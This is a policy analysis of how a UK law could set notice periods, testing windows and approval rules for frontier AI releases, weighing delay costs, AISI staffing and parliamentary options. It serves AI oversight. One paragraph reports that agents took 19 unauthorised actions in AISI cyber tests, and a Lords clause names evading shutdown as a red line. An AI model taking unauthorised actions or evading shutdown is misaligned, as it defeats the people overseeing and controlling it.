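If attackers find a way to make a model produce working malware, the developer should be able to fix it immediately. The law should allow urgent security fixes without advance notice, provided the developer reports them to AISI within a day. AISI would still need to test the result afterwards, since a filter that stops one attack can make another possible. The exemption should cover only the fix, or a company could include a more capable model in the same update and call it a security release.

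A research exemption should cover only some research uses. Access for AISI, METR or a university team evaluating a model should not count as first outside use, because otherwise testing would itself require notice. The same can apply to a small group of named researchers who use the model on the developer's servers. The exemption should not cover giving researchers downloadable weights, which can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. The EU AI Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, a boundary that Kwon and Casper consider fairly narrow. It would be useful to include "solely" in a British law, because companies also use their research models to run the business.

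Most new models are well below the frontier and should be exempt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier only if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would require government testing before release for a smaller group of "frontier-defining" models, whose abilities may be new.

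An exemption for models more than a year behind the frontier reasonably assumes that society has had a year to adapt to their abilities. This assumption is weakest when a company has restricted access to the older model. Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a long simulated network attack in April 2026. By May 2027, an open-weight model with the same skill might be more than a year behind the frontier, yet it could be the first with that skill that anyone could download. The exemption should therefore compare a new model with others that the public can obtain in the same form, and it should not cover any model that exceeds AISI's thresholds for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons.

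### A register of covered developers

A register of developers would settle many of these questions before a launch. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law requires large developers to register, while California's does not, so officials there must work out whom the law covers. They add that registration identifies the companies but not the models they use internally, so the early notice would still be necessary.

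The law could presume that a registered developer must give notice of every new general-purpose model and every material change unless the developer shows that an exemption applies. AISI would then not have to prove that the model was at the frontier. Each entry in the register could list the company in the group responsible for filing, the last version AISI assessed, the hosts that offer it and the updates that an agreed plan allows. If ten developers each made 30 changes a year and agreed plans covered nine in ten of those changes, AISI would have 30 doubtful cases to consider instead of 300.

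The register would be short. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2024. The number has probably grown since, but a higher threshold would keep the list manageable. Companies should have to add themselves when they plan a large enough training run, because a formal designation like the CMA's could take longer than the training. Reports from cloud companies would help AISI find developers that failed to register. AISI would also need the power to add a developer that reached the frontier with little compute, though it might learn of such a company only after its first release.

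## What a waiting period costs and whether foreign developers would accept it

A notice period delays a launch only if it lasts longer than the work the developer still has to do. While AISI tests a release candidate, the developer is usually running its own safety tests, fixing bugs, reserving computing capacity and briefing customers. Let *N* be the notice period, as before, and *g* the time the developer would have taken between notification and launch if there were no law. The delay that the law adds is

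*d* = max(0, *N* − *g*).

A notice period of 20 working days would add no delay for a developer that needs 20 working days before release anyway, and would add 8 working days for one that needs only 12.

The dates when outside testers got access give a rough estimate of *g*. METR had GPT-5 about 20 working days before release, so a 20-day notice period would have added no delay. It had GPT-4.5 for only five working days, so the same notice period would have delayed release by 15. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 eight working days before launch, which implies a delay of 12. Actual delays could be shorter, because a developer facing a legal deadline would probably open access sooner, or longer, if the notice period could begin only with the release candidate rather than a checkpoint.

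### How often developers release models

How much a delay matters depends on how soon the next model arrives. The table pairs leading models from 2025 and 2026 with a later release by the same developer. It excludes small models and minor updates, and the intervals between releases would be shorter under a law that covered them. The last column gives the share of each interval in which British users would have lacked the earlier model if the developer had held it back in Britain for four weeks.

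| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Interval | Share lost to a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 48 days | 58% |
| OpenAI | o3, 16 April 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 113 days | 25% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September 2026 | 19 days | All |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 days | 32% |
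| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 75 days | 37% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 55 days | 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 56 days | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 days | 38% |
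| Anthropic | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 84 days | 33% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | 21 days | All |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 238 days | 12% |

The median interval is 73 days, or about ten weeks. If a developer releases a model every *R* weeks and each one reaches Britain *d* weeks late, British users are without the newest model for a fraction *d*/*R* of the time. With a four-week delay, that is half the time (4/8) for a developer on an eight-week cycle and about 15% (4/26) for one that releases every six months. If a developer releases models less than four weeks apart, British users never have the newest one.

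A four-week wait delays each launch but need not reduce the number of releases, because a developer can train its next model while the last one waits. If the same engineers have to look after the waiting model before they can start on the next, an eight-week cycle becomes a twelve-week one, and releases fall from 6.5 a year to 4.3. For a developer that releases every six months, they fall from two a year to 1.7.

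Fable 5 had something like an unplanned waiting period. RUSI notes that the American export order came three days after the model's launch. Officials took 18 days to lift the controls, more than a fifth of the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic survived this, and a delay that a company can plan for should do less damage than one that cuts off paying customers overnight.

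### Sales, users and defenders

A short delay mainly costs a developer the extra revenue the new model would bring in, since customers keep paying for the old one. Suppose a developer earns £20 million a week in Britain and the new model would raise that by 5%. A four-week delay in Britain would cost it £4 million. If Britain accounts for 4% of its worldwide sales and it delays the release everywhere, the cost would be 25 times as high, or £100 million. It could lose more if customers moved to a rival that had already launched.

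These figures are illustrative, but given the gap between them, most developers would launch on time elsewhere and four weeks later in Britain. A delay confined to Britain would protect people from misuse of the model by British users and give local defenders some time, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from using the model against a British hospital. It would achieve even less for open-weight models, because British users could download a copy from a foreign site.

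British users would bear part of the cost. Organisations in Britain increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so rules on the underlying models could affect products in many industries, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee uses OECD estimates to calculate that the gain from AI could be up to £38 billion of additional output each year. If all of that gain arrived four weeks late, the economy would be smaller by 4/52 of it, or about £2.9 billion a year. This is a rough ceiling, and the true figure must be far lower, because most firms take months to adopt a new model and would have the previous one in the meantime.

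Delay could also hurt defenders, who use the same models as attackers to find flaws in software. If a model that is unusually good at this goes on sale abroad in May and in Britain in June, British security teams spend a month without a tool that attackers abroad may already be using. The law could reduce this problem by letting AISI approve early use by named defenders, such as the National Cyber Security Centre and the companies that write hospital software.

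### Leaked plans and stolen models

A rival could use the launch date in a notice to time its own announcement, and if the developer is a listed company, someone could trade on the information. Under the Freedom of Information Act, officials can withhold information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure. An AI law that made it an offence to disclose a notice would protect developers better, because the Act exempts any information that another statute forbids officials to release, without weighing the public interest. AISI could also protect notices with the code names and limits on staff access that it already uses for its tests.

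The risk of theft depends on how testers access the model. With black-box access, they send prompts and see only the answers. With grey-box access they may see some of its inner workings, and with white-box access they can examine the weights. A thief who steals a tester's password to a model on the developer's servers can misuse the model until someone closes the account, but can copy it only by reaching a computer that holds the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper, recommends that developers, evaluators and governments adopt shared definitions of these access levels and not let security concerns get in the way of evaluations that matter for safety.

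Testing also carries risks. In AISI's cyber tests in late July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Seventeen involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the agents' full ability. AISI found no resulting harm, but a developer could fairly ask how it would contain a model without safeguards before agreeing to hand one over.

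### What the extra time can buy

Tests before a release sometimes find faults serious enough to stop it. In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra 6.1, even though its annual developer conference was the next day, because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal testing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Cancels Release of Newest Model Due to Safety Concerns* (2026). This shows that a developer will sometimes accept a much bigger setback than a four-week delay. But OpenAI's own staff found the problem, so the case supports testing in general more than it supports government testing.

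A delay is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance that the extra days expose a serious fault, multiplied by the harm that fixing it would prevent. If that chance is one in 50, a £4 million delay is worthwhile when the fault would have done at least £200 million of damage, and a £100 million worldwide delay is worthwhile when it would have done at least £5 billion. Nobody knows the actual chance, and it must vary a great deal between a minor update and a new model with much greater hacking ability.

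Some of the benefit of advance notice requires no delay to the release. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. A warning of that kind a month before launch would give operators of power grids and hospitals time to patch their systems before the release and a deadline for doing so. In an interview with Ahmed (2026), *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, Narayan, the AI minister, argued that testing is "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries must harden their defences.

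### The Business Secretary's objection

On the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave the government's main argument against legislation, warning that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He thought a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Passing a law to make the risks go away was "not as easy" as it sounded (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

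Reynolds conflated laws to slow AI development with a duty to let AISI test models. He pointed out that competition between the United States and China drives much of the race, which is a good reason to doubt that Parliament could slow development. But a testing duty could work without slowing development in either country. His warning about access applies to both kinds of law, and it is partly about security, because Britain could be left without the technology it needs to deal with the risks. He does not oppose all regulation. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) describes his position as regulating the risks without slowing access to the technology.

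The Guardian reported the same day that officials fear the AI Security Institute (AISI) could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. There is some evidence for this, since RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI has been careful not to look like one. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A law could give enforcement to another body and leave testing to AISI, but developers would still know that an alarming result might reach the regulator.

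Companies have kept products out of Europe before. Google opened its chatbot Bard to British and American users on 21 March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until 13 July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images excluded people and companies based in the EU. So the danger Reynolds described is real, although in Google's case the EU got the product after 16 weeks. Britain's population is roughly 15% the size of the EU's, so it has less bargaining power.

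Avoiding legislation may keep developers friendlier, but it hasn't secured Britain's access to frontier models. Britain lost access first through the American export order in June and then when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI. That release came less than eight weeks after Narayan told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, as eWEEK reported.

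### The replies from MPs and MI6

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is plainly right legally, but whether developers would accept those terms is a commercial question. His committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. If so, wider use later could justify a few weeks of delay. The committee does not estimate the size of that benefit, so it is hard to weigh against the drawbacks of waiting.

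The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for testing before release. She told the Doha Forum in Qatar that "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in Constantin's paraphrase, to open their models to independent testers, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Her proposal included open-weight models, to which her remark about recall applies most literally.

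Metreweli wanted testing to become normal practice everywhere but did not ask for a British statute, so she and Reynolds could both be right. The government hopes to achieve this through its G20 presidency in 2027. That route has obstacles too, since Ahmed cites reports that the White House has warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations end, according to Business Quarter.

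### What each duty would give developers to object to

The argument that developers would withhold models from the UK is weakest against a duty that requires only notice. The developer would send a short document and launch on the day it had planned. It would probably object that the document could leak and that twenty other countries would copy the duty, each with its own form and deadline. Neither objection seems reason enough to give up British customers, especially for a company that already notifies the European Commission of its training runs. The duty becomes more burdensome if developers have to give notice so early that managers must set a release date before they are ready.

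Giving testers access as well as notice requires more of the developer, which has to provide accounts, staff time and perhaps a version without safeguards. It also risks a tester leaking something or a lawyer later using the findings in court. The leading American developers have accepted most of this voluntarily, but some might resist a legal duty because it would bind them even when they would rather decline.

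The hardest case would be a US government ban on sharing a model with AISI. The developer could not obey both countries, and its safest choice would be to leave Britain out of the release. An exemption for developers under a foreign legal ban would keep them in the British market, but it would let another government decide when AISI could test. If the exemption also covered informal requests, like the White House's in September, developers could claim it very easily.

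Reynolds's objection is strongest against a full standstill, because a standstill gives the developer a direct financial reason to serve Britain last. If a developer releases a new model every eight weeks, a four-week hold would leave British users without the latest one half the time. A fixed limit would at least let the company plan. An open-ended hold could lead it to skip some models in Britain, because a model that spends ten weeks in review may be out of date when it arrives. Early clearance, which merger authorities use for harmless deals, would shorten the wait for most models but would not help a company that has to announce its release date in advance.

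### Sharing the window with American or European testers

Developers would lose less time if governments tested a model at the same time. The American order allows up to 30 days, or about 21 working days, before trusted partners get a model. If a developer gave its model to both countries on the same day, a British notice period of 20 working days would end before the American one, so Britain would add no delay. If AISI had to wait until the Americans finished, the two periods would total about 41 working days, or more than eight weeks.

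Testers could also divide the work, with one country concentrating on hacking and the other on biology. They could use the same accounts and security terms, and each could repeat a few of the other's most important tests. AISI already works with its US counterpart, which its October post calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But the NSA's benchmark is classified, so American officials might tell AISI that a model had crossed a threshold without being able to explain how they knew, and AISI could not check the warning. The American framework also reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so Britain would have no partner for testing the releases that are hardest to undo.

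A partnership with the EU could combine the AI Office's legal powers with AISI's testing experience. But the EU has no fixed testing window for Britain to join, and developers that distrust regulators might be slower to give AISI a model if they expected the AI Office to see the results. An agreement would have to cover who may see the findings and what happens if only one side is satisfied.

### How many models AISI could test at once

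Metreweli contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, a share of 0.004%. The comparison is not very informative, because most of the £2 trillion has nothing to do with testing. A large part of it goes to chips and data centres. If AISI spent its whole budget on 20 major releases a year, it would have £4 million for each. The October Budget package included another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by half.

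Staff matter more than money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than a hundred. But many of them do research unrelated to any particular launch.

The average number of models under test equals the number arriving each week multiplied by the number of weeks each test takes. If four developers each released a major model every eight weeks, one would arrive every two weeks on average. Testing a major model took 32 working days, or 6.4 weeks, in the earlier example, so AISI would have an average of 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2 models under test. At 12 people per model, it would need about 38 people. If each developer released a major model every six months instead, AISI would have about one model under test at a time and need about 12 people.

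AISI would need more testers than the average suggests when several launches fall close together. Between 1 and 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched six models: Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If each had needed the full 32 working days of testing before launch, all six would have been under test at once for 17 working days, and AISI would have needed 72 people during that time. Testers could reuse some of their work across closely related models, but AISI would still run short of particular experts, such as biologists with security clearance, well before it ran short of staff overall.

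Under a notice-only law, AISI examines some models less thoroughly when it has too few staff to test all those arriving in a month. Under a standstill without a time limit, developers would wait for staff to become free, and the companies that release most often would wait the most. Advance notice helps AISI foresee such a month and borrow experts or arrange earlier access to some of the models.

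## Notice periods a UK law could set, compared

Suppose an American developer is training a major new model that AISI has never used. Training crosses the EU's compute threshold on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer finalises its release candidate on Monday 21 June and plans to launch worldwide four weeks later, on Monday 19 July.

### One release under nine rules

The table shows how each rule would work if Parliament copied it for AI models. Each count excludes the day the period starts, and the developer can launch on the day it ends. The last column gives the working days left for testing after subtracting the 17 that set-up, reporting, fixes and retesting took in the earlier example of a major new model.

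| Rule | Starts | Ends | Effect on the 19 July launch | Working days for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-style filing | Due by 15 March | No waiting period | None; 126 days' warning | None guaranteed |
| California-style report | Due by 19 July | No waiting period | None | None |
| 5-working-day wait, as for designated digital firms | 21 June | 28 June | None | 0 |
| US-style voluntary review, up to 30 days | 21 June | 19 July | None | 3, if the developer agrees |
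| 20-working-day window | 21 June | 19 July | None | 3 |
| 30-day wait, as for US mergers | 21 June | 21 July | 2 days late | 5 |
| 30-working-day review, as under the National Security and Investment Act | 21 June | 2 August | 14 days late | 13 |
| 40-working-day review, as in the CMA's first phase | 21 June | 16 August | 28 days late | 23 |
| Chinese-style approval, three to six months | 21 June | 21 September to 21 December | 64 to 155 days late | Not comparable |

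The EU-style filing gives the longest warning but includes no test. The five-working-day wait is over by the time testers have agreed terms and connected to the model. A 20-working-day window and a 30-calendar-day wait end two days apart. Only the 40-working-day review leaves enough time for the three-week human study, but it delays the launch more than any other rule with a fixed limit.

The definition of a working day slightly affects these dates. In 2027, Monday 12 July is a public holiday in Northern Ireland and Monday 2 August is one in Scotland. If the law excluded public holidays in any part of the UK, the 20-day window would end on 20 July, a day after the planned launch, and the 40-day review would end on 18 August.

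If the law also required an early notice by 15 March, AISI would have 14 weeks to prepare before 21 June. If it finished most of its work on a checkpoint in that time, it would need about 18 working days with the release candidate. It would connect on 22 June, repeat the important tests by 29 June, and have its report and the developer's reply by 6 July. Fixes and retesting would take until 15 July, leaving two working days to spare.

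A notice period of 20 working days is reasonable for a major model if AISI has already had access to a checkpoint. Without that early access, AISI would need 32 working days, until 4 August, and would have to start every test at the same time. Running the tests one tier at a time would take 45 working days, until 23 August.

### The periods that British proposals leave out

No prominent British proposal seems to specify how many days must pass between notification and release. Several would give AISI or a new regulator the power to test or block models, without setting a timetable.

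Members of the House of Lords came closest in August, with amendments listed on UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Baroness Kidron, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Harding proposed a clause on "red lines", such as evading shutdown, attacking critical infrastructure and helping to develop biological weapons. AISI would have to assess and approve an AI product before anyone could offer it in the UK, but the clause sets no deadline for AISI to do so. The sponsors described the red lines as a minimum standard for frontier AI, in keeping with an international campaign launched at the UN.

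Clement-Jones also proposed a clause that would let AISI set safety standards, inspect frontier systems and suspend those that failed. AISI could use these powers only where a system posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. The clause would require ministers to make regulations on "notice, representations, appeal and enforcement". Here, "notice" probably means warning a company about enforcement action, not warning AISI about a launch.

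Peers were willing to put deadlines in the bill for other purposes. Harding wanted organisations to report near misses within 72 hours and to file a final report on an incident within a month. Another clause would let ministers shut down an AI system in an emergency and give them seven days to explain the shutdown to Parliament. All these deadlines run from an event that has already happened.

The government's own amendments leave the timing to ministers. A later list from the UK Parliament includes a power to stop operators of essential services from using a supplier's products on national security grounds. Ministers could require operators to refer certain purchases to them first, and could make regulations setting the time for a decision and when they may extend or pause it. But the operator would make the referral, so at best the government would hear about a model from a buyer.

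In October the government tabled a clause aimed more directly at AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October, apparently the same one, whose purpose is to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. If Smith's reading is right, the clause is hard to reconcile with Jonathan Reynolds's claim in December that a legal duty to test models would be counter-productive. On Telecompaper's narrower account, officials would mostly investigate models that had already caused security incidents.

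In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator because developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The report discusses testing before sale and prior approval for high-risk activities, but its summary gives no time limit for either. The government had two months to answer the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The business committee's summary also gives no time limit, though it argues that regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

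Labour's plan in opposition came closest to an early notification duty. Sumability's *Labour Proposes Mandatory Safety Testing and Data Sharing for AI Firms* reports that developers would have had to disclose that they were building a highly capable system, test it and share the results with AISI. Peter Kyle argued that legislators had fallen behind on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. By the time the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* appeared, media reports said the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The commitments had no minimum testing time, so making them binding would not have created one.

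The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, set five tests for a bill, including how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy and what powers regulators would have to intervene, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards on frontier models. It has also drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit superintelligent systems. A notice period does little for prohibited systems, though the bill's monitoring powers would still have to cover models just below the prohibited level.

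The lack of specific notice periods is understandable while people are still arguing about whether to legislate. But if ministers accepted any of these proposals now, they would have to choose the period with almost no British debate to guide them.

### Four possible duties

The table sets out four duties that Parliament could impose on a developer releasing a major new model. The notice periods come from the estimates above, and the other terms are based on merger control rules where those are useful.

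| Duty | Length | Clock starts | Late access | Early clearance | AISI misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 20 working days | Complete filing with a release date | No effect on the launch | AISI may accept shorter notice | No decision to miss; launch goes ahead |
| Guaranteed testing window | 20 working days | Testers log in to the release candidate | Launch moves back day for day | AISI ends the window when it has finished | Launch goes ahead |
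| Extendable standstill | 20 working days, plus up to 12 for stated reasons | Testers log in to the release candidate | Clock stops until access works | AISI decides within 5 working days whether it needs the rest | Launch goes ahead, but AISI can still act later |
| Full approval | 45 working days | Complete application, including working access | Clock stops until access works | AISI may approve at any time | Launch waits; a minister must decide within 10 more working days |

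#### Notice only

The developer in the example would file by 21 June and launch on 19 July, whatever AISI thought of the model. AISI could ask for access, and the developer could refuse or offer three days. This duty would give officials time to prepare and early warning if a developer did not intend to cooperate, so that a minister could telephone its chief executive before the launch.

Because the duty requires so little, it could cover launches abroad. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule covering products "made available within the United Kingdom", as in the red-lines clause, would not have applied to the release that did most to start the argument in Britain. A duty covering launches anywhere by developers with British customers would have required Anthropic to give 20 working days' notice by 3 August 2026. *International Governance through Domestic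 Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, an Oxford proposal, suggests a similar reach, covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. Such a duty would be very hard to enforce against a company with no British business, but the company could at least send a short filing without changing its plans.

The law should let AISI reject an incomplete filing. Two working days would be enough to check that it includes the model's name, the release date and a contact person. If AISI did not object by then, the filing would count as complete.

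#### A guaranteed testing window

Under this duty, the 20 working days start only when testers can use the release candidate with the tools and settings the law specifies. If the developer opens the accounts on 28 June instead of 21 June, the launch moves to 26 July. If the accounts fail for two days in July, the launch moves by two more days. A delay by the developer therefore postpones its own launch, and AISI does not have to prove that the delay was deliberate.

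This is a standstill of fixed length. The developer cannot lawfully launch until testers have had the set number of days, and AISI cannot extend the period, even if it finds something alarming. That limit is the main attraction for developers, who would know on 21 June that the period ends on 19 July, as long as the accounts work.

AISI would also need a deadline within the window, because findings delivered on the last day would leave the developer no time to fix anything. Requiring the findings by the thirteenth working day, 8 July, would leave seven working days for fixes and retesting. Those fixes should not restart the window, since a restart would give developers a reason to leave faults alone. But adding a new tool or relaxing a filter during those seven days should restart it, because AISI would then be testing a different product.

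AISI might report on 8 July that the model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, and the developer could still launch it unchanged on 19 July. How much this matters depends on how developers respond to such findings. OpenAI withheld Astra 6.1 because of its own tests, which suggests that a company that takes the risk seriously will often hold back a model after a clear warning. This example is less reassuring about a developer that is under severe commercial pressure or disputes the finding.

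#### A standstill that AISI can extend

The extendable standstill deals with that case. It begins like the guaranteed window, but AISI can extend it once, by up to 12 working days, if it gives a reason that the law recognises. The maximum of 32 working days matches the estimate for a major model that AISI has never used. In the example, the standstill would end by 4 August at the latest.

Three reasons seem defensible:

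- the tests have found a dangerous ability or a serious weakness in the safeguards, and the fix is not ready;
- the developer has changed the model materially since testing began;
- AISI had no chance to test an earlier version and needs the time to finish a specified test.

A shortage of staff should not be on the list of reasons for an extension. It is a real problem, but if AISI could cite it, the extension would soon become routine, and developers would have to delay releases because the government had trouble hiring.

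AISI should have to announce an extension by the fifteenth working day, 12 July, because a company that hears about it on the morning of the launch will already have briefed customers and bought advertising. It should give the developer written reasons and say what would end the extension early. It could withhold details from the public if they would help an attacker.

The developer also needs a quick way to challenge the decision. Clement-Jones proposed letting companies appeal certain penalties under the cyber bill to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, within 28 days. That deadline is suitable for a fine, but here 28 days is the entire period between the release candidate and the planned launch, so a tribunal would have to hear the case within a few days for the appeal to be useful.

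To allow early clearance, AISI would decide by 28 June whether it needed the remaining three weeks. It might not need them if the model turned out weaker than expected or differed little from a checkpoint AISI had already tested. Credible test results from another government could also shorten the wait, but AISI would have to see enough of those tests to judge them. The Oxford proposal would have Britain rely on foreign regulators' assurances where possible and keep a power to act directly in emergencies.

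#### Approval before release

Full approval would keep the model off the British market until AISI agrees to its release, as the red-lines clause would require. With 45 working days, AISI could run the quick tests first and commission the slow ones only if the results gave cause for concern. The launch would move to 23 August, five weeks later than planned.

The red-lines clause lacks a deadline, but its more serious problem is that it asks the developer to show that a product is "not capable" of crossing the lines, which no amount of testing can prove. If AISI read the clause strictly, it could never approve a powerful general-purpose model. AISI would presumably read it less strictly, but then the standard would be whatever AISI decided was good enough. A workable approval rule would need to specify which tests, how much testing effort and what score are sufficient.

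The clause also covers only AI products that count as "relevant digital services", a legal category that includes search engines. It is unclear whether that category includes AI models, so Kidron and Clement-Jones tabled a separate amendment to find out.

Under an approval rule, unlike the other duties, a developer cannot release a dangerous model just by waiting for a deadline to pass. This is a strong reason to require approval where a mistake would be permanent, but a weaker one where the developer can switch the model off.

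### When AISI misses its deadline

Limits on AISI would be as important a part of the law as the developer's obligations, which receive most of the debate. The law could set a minimum notice period for the developer to guarantee testers some time, and a maximum period for AISI to guarantee that testing eventually ends.

Without a maximum, a modest staff shortage can cause long waits. If four developers each release a major model every eight weeks, AISI receives 26 a year. If it can finish testing only 20, six are waiting after a year, and a newly submitted model waits 6/20 of a year, or nearly 16 weeks, before testing starts. After two years the wait is about 31 weeks, by which time the developer would have released three or four newer models elsewhere.

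A 20-working-day limit would make AISI's staff shortage visible at once, though it would not add staff. AISI would have to choose six models for a lighter test and give the rest the full one, so some risk would go undetected. With an open-ended wait, AISI could avoid that choice by holding every model, and British users and security teams would suffer from the delay.

Careful officials will also tend to ask for more time, even when the chance of finding anything is small. If AISI clears a model that later helps someone attack a power station, the public will know who cleared it, but few people outside the company will notice if AISI holds a harmless model for an extra month. In merger control, stages without a fixed limit have lengthened, and AISI's decision on whether a filing is complete would be another such stage unless the law capped it.

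The law must then specify what happens if AISI has not responded by the time limit. Treating silence as clearance lets the developer launch and puts the risk of AISI's delay on the public, while treating it as refusal puts that risk on the developer. The law can also pass the decision to someone else, such as a minister, who has to answer for it in Parliament.

For models on the developer's servers, a lack of response from AISI by the deadline should probably count as clearance, provided AISI keeps its power to test after launch and can ask for a suspension if it finds a serious fault. This clearance should never protect a developer that gave false information or tested one version and launched another. AISI would need to record each deadline it missed. A government amendment to the cyber bill would require annual figures on the orders that ministers give about suppliers, and AISI could publish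 similar figures on missed deadlines and extensions without naming any model.

The law should limit when the clock can stop, or AISI could extend testing past the maximum period by repeatedly asking questions. The clock should stop only when testers cannot use the model or lack something on a published list, and it should resume as soon as they have what they were missing. Under the National Security and Investment Act, the clock also resumes when the deadline for supplying information passes. That rule would be a mistake for model access, because a developer could refuse to give testers access and wait for the period to end.

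### Act, regulations or code

Parliament could set the notice period in the Act, let ministers set it by regulations, or leave it to a code of practice. A period set in the Act is clear and hard to weaken quietly, but changing it usually takes another Act. The time needed for testing changes much faster than Parliament passes Acts, because longer agent tasks lengthen some tests and automation shortens others.

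A code is the easiest to revise, but a company can argue for less time than the code recommends, as it can with the EU's 20 business days. A developer that wants to launch next week will probably do so, and AISI would have to win the argument before it could start testing.

Regulations lie between the two. They bind developers, and ministers can replace them within months. Parliament's scrutiny depends on the procedure. Under the affirmative procedure both Houses must approve a draft, while under the negative procedure the regulations take effect unless one House votes them down, which rarely happens. In its amendments on suppliers, the government chose the affirmative procedure for setting up the referral scheme but the negative one for the time limit on decisions, including the power to extend or pause it. If the same split applied to AI releases, the time limit would get the least scrutiny,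 although it is the rule that matters most to developers.

Peers are also wary of letting ministers rewrite an Act by regulations. Clement-Jones tabled two amendments to remove such powers from the cyber bill, as the Lords committee on delegated powers had recommended. Those powers concerned codes of practice and official reports, not waiting periods, but peers would surely object in the same way to a power to change a standstill from 20 days to 200.

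Parliament could avoid most of this by putting a range in the Act and the exact number in regulations. The Act would set out the duty, the event that starts the clock, the grounds for an extension and what happens if AISI misses its deadline. It would also bar ministers from setting the period for a major model below 10 working days or above 45, including any extension. Regulations under the affirmative procedure would initially set the period at 20 working days, with the 12-day extension. A code would cover details that change from month to month, such as which tests AISI runs, what access it needs and how it shares results.

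After a sudden change, ministers might still need to lengthen the period without waiting for Parliament to debate it. The government's amendments include an urgent procedure for naming the organisations that ministers can give orders to. Regulations made this way take effect immediately but lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve them. The same procedure could let ministers lengthen a testing window, within the limits in the Act, after someone discovered a new kind of attack. For ordinary changes, the minimum eight-week consultation that Clement-Jones proposed would give developers fair warning.

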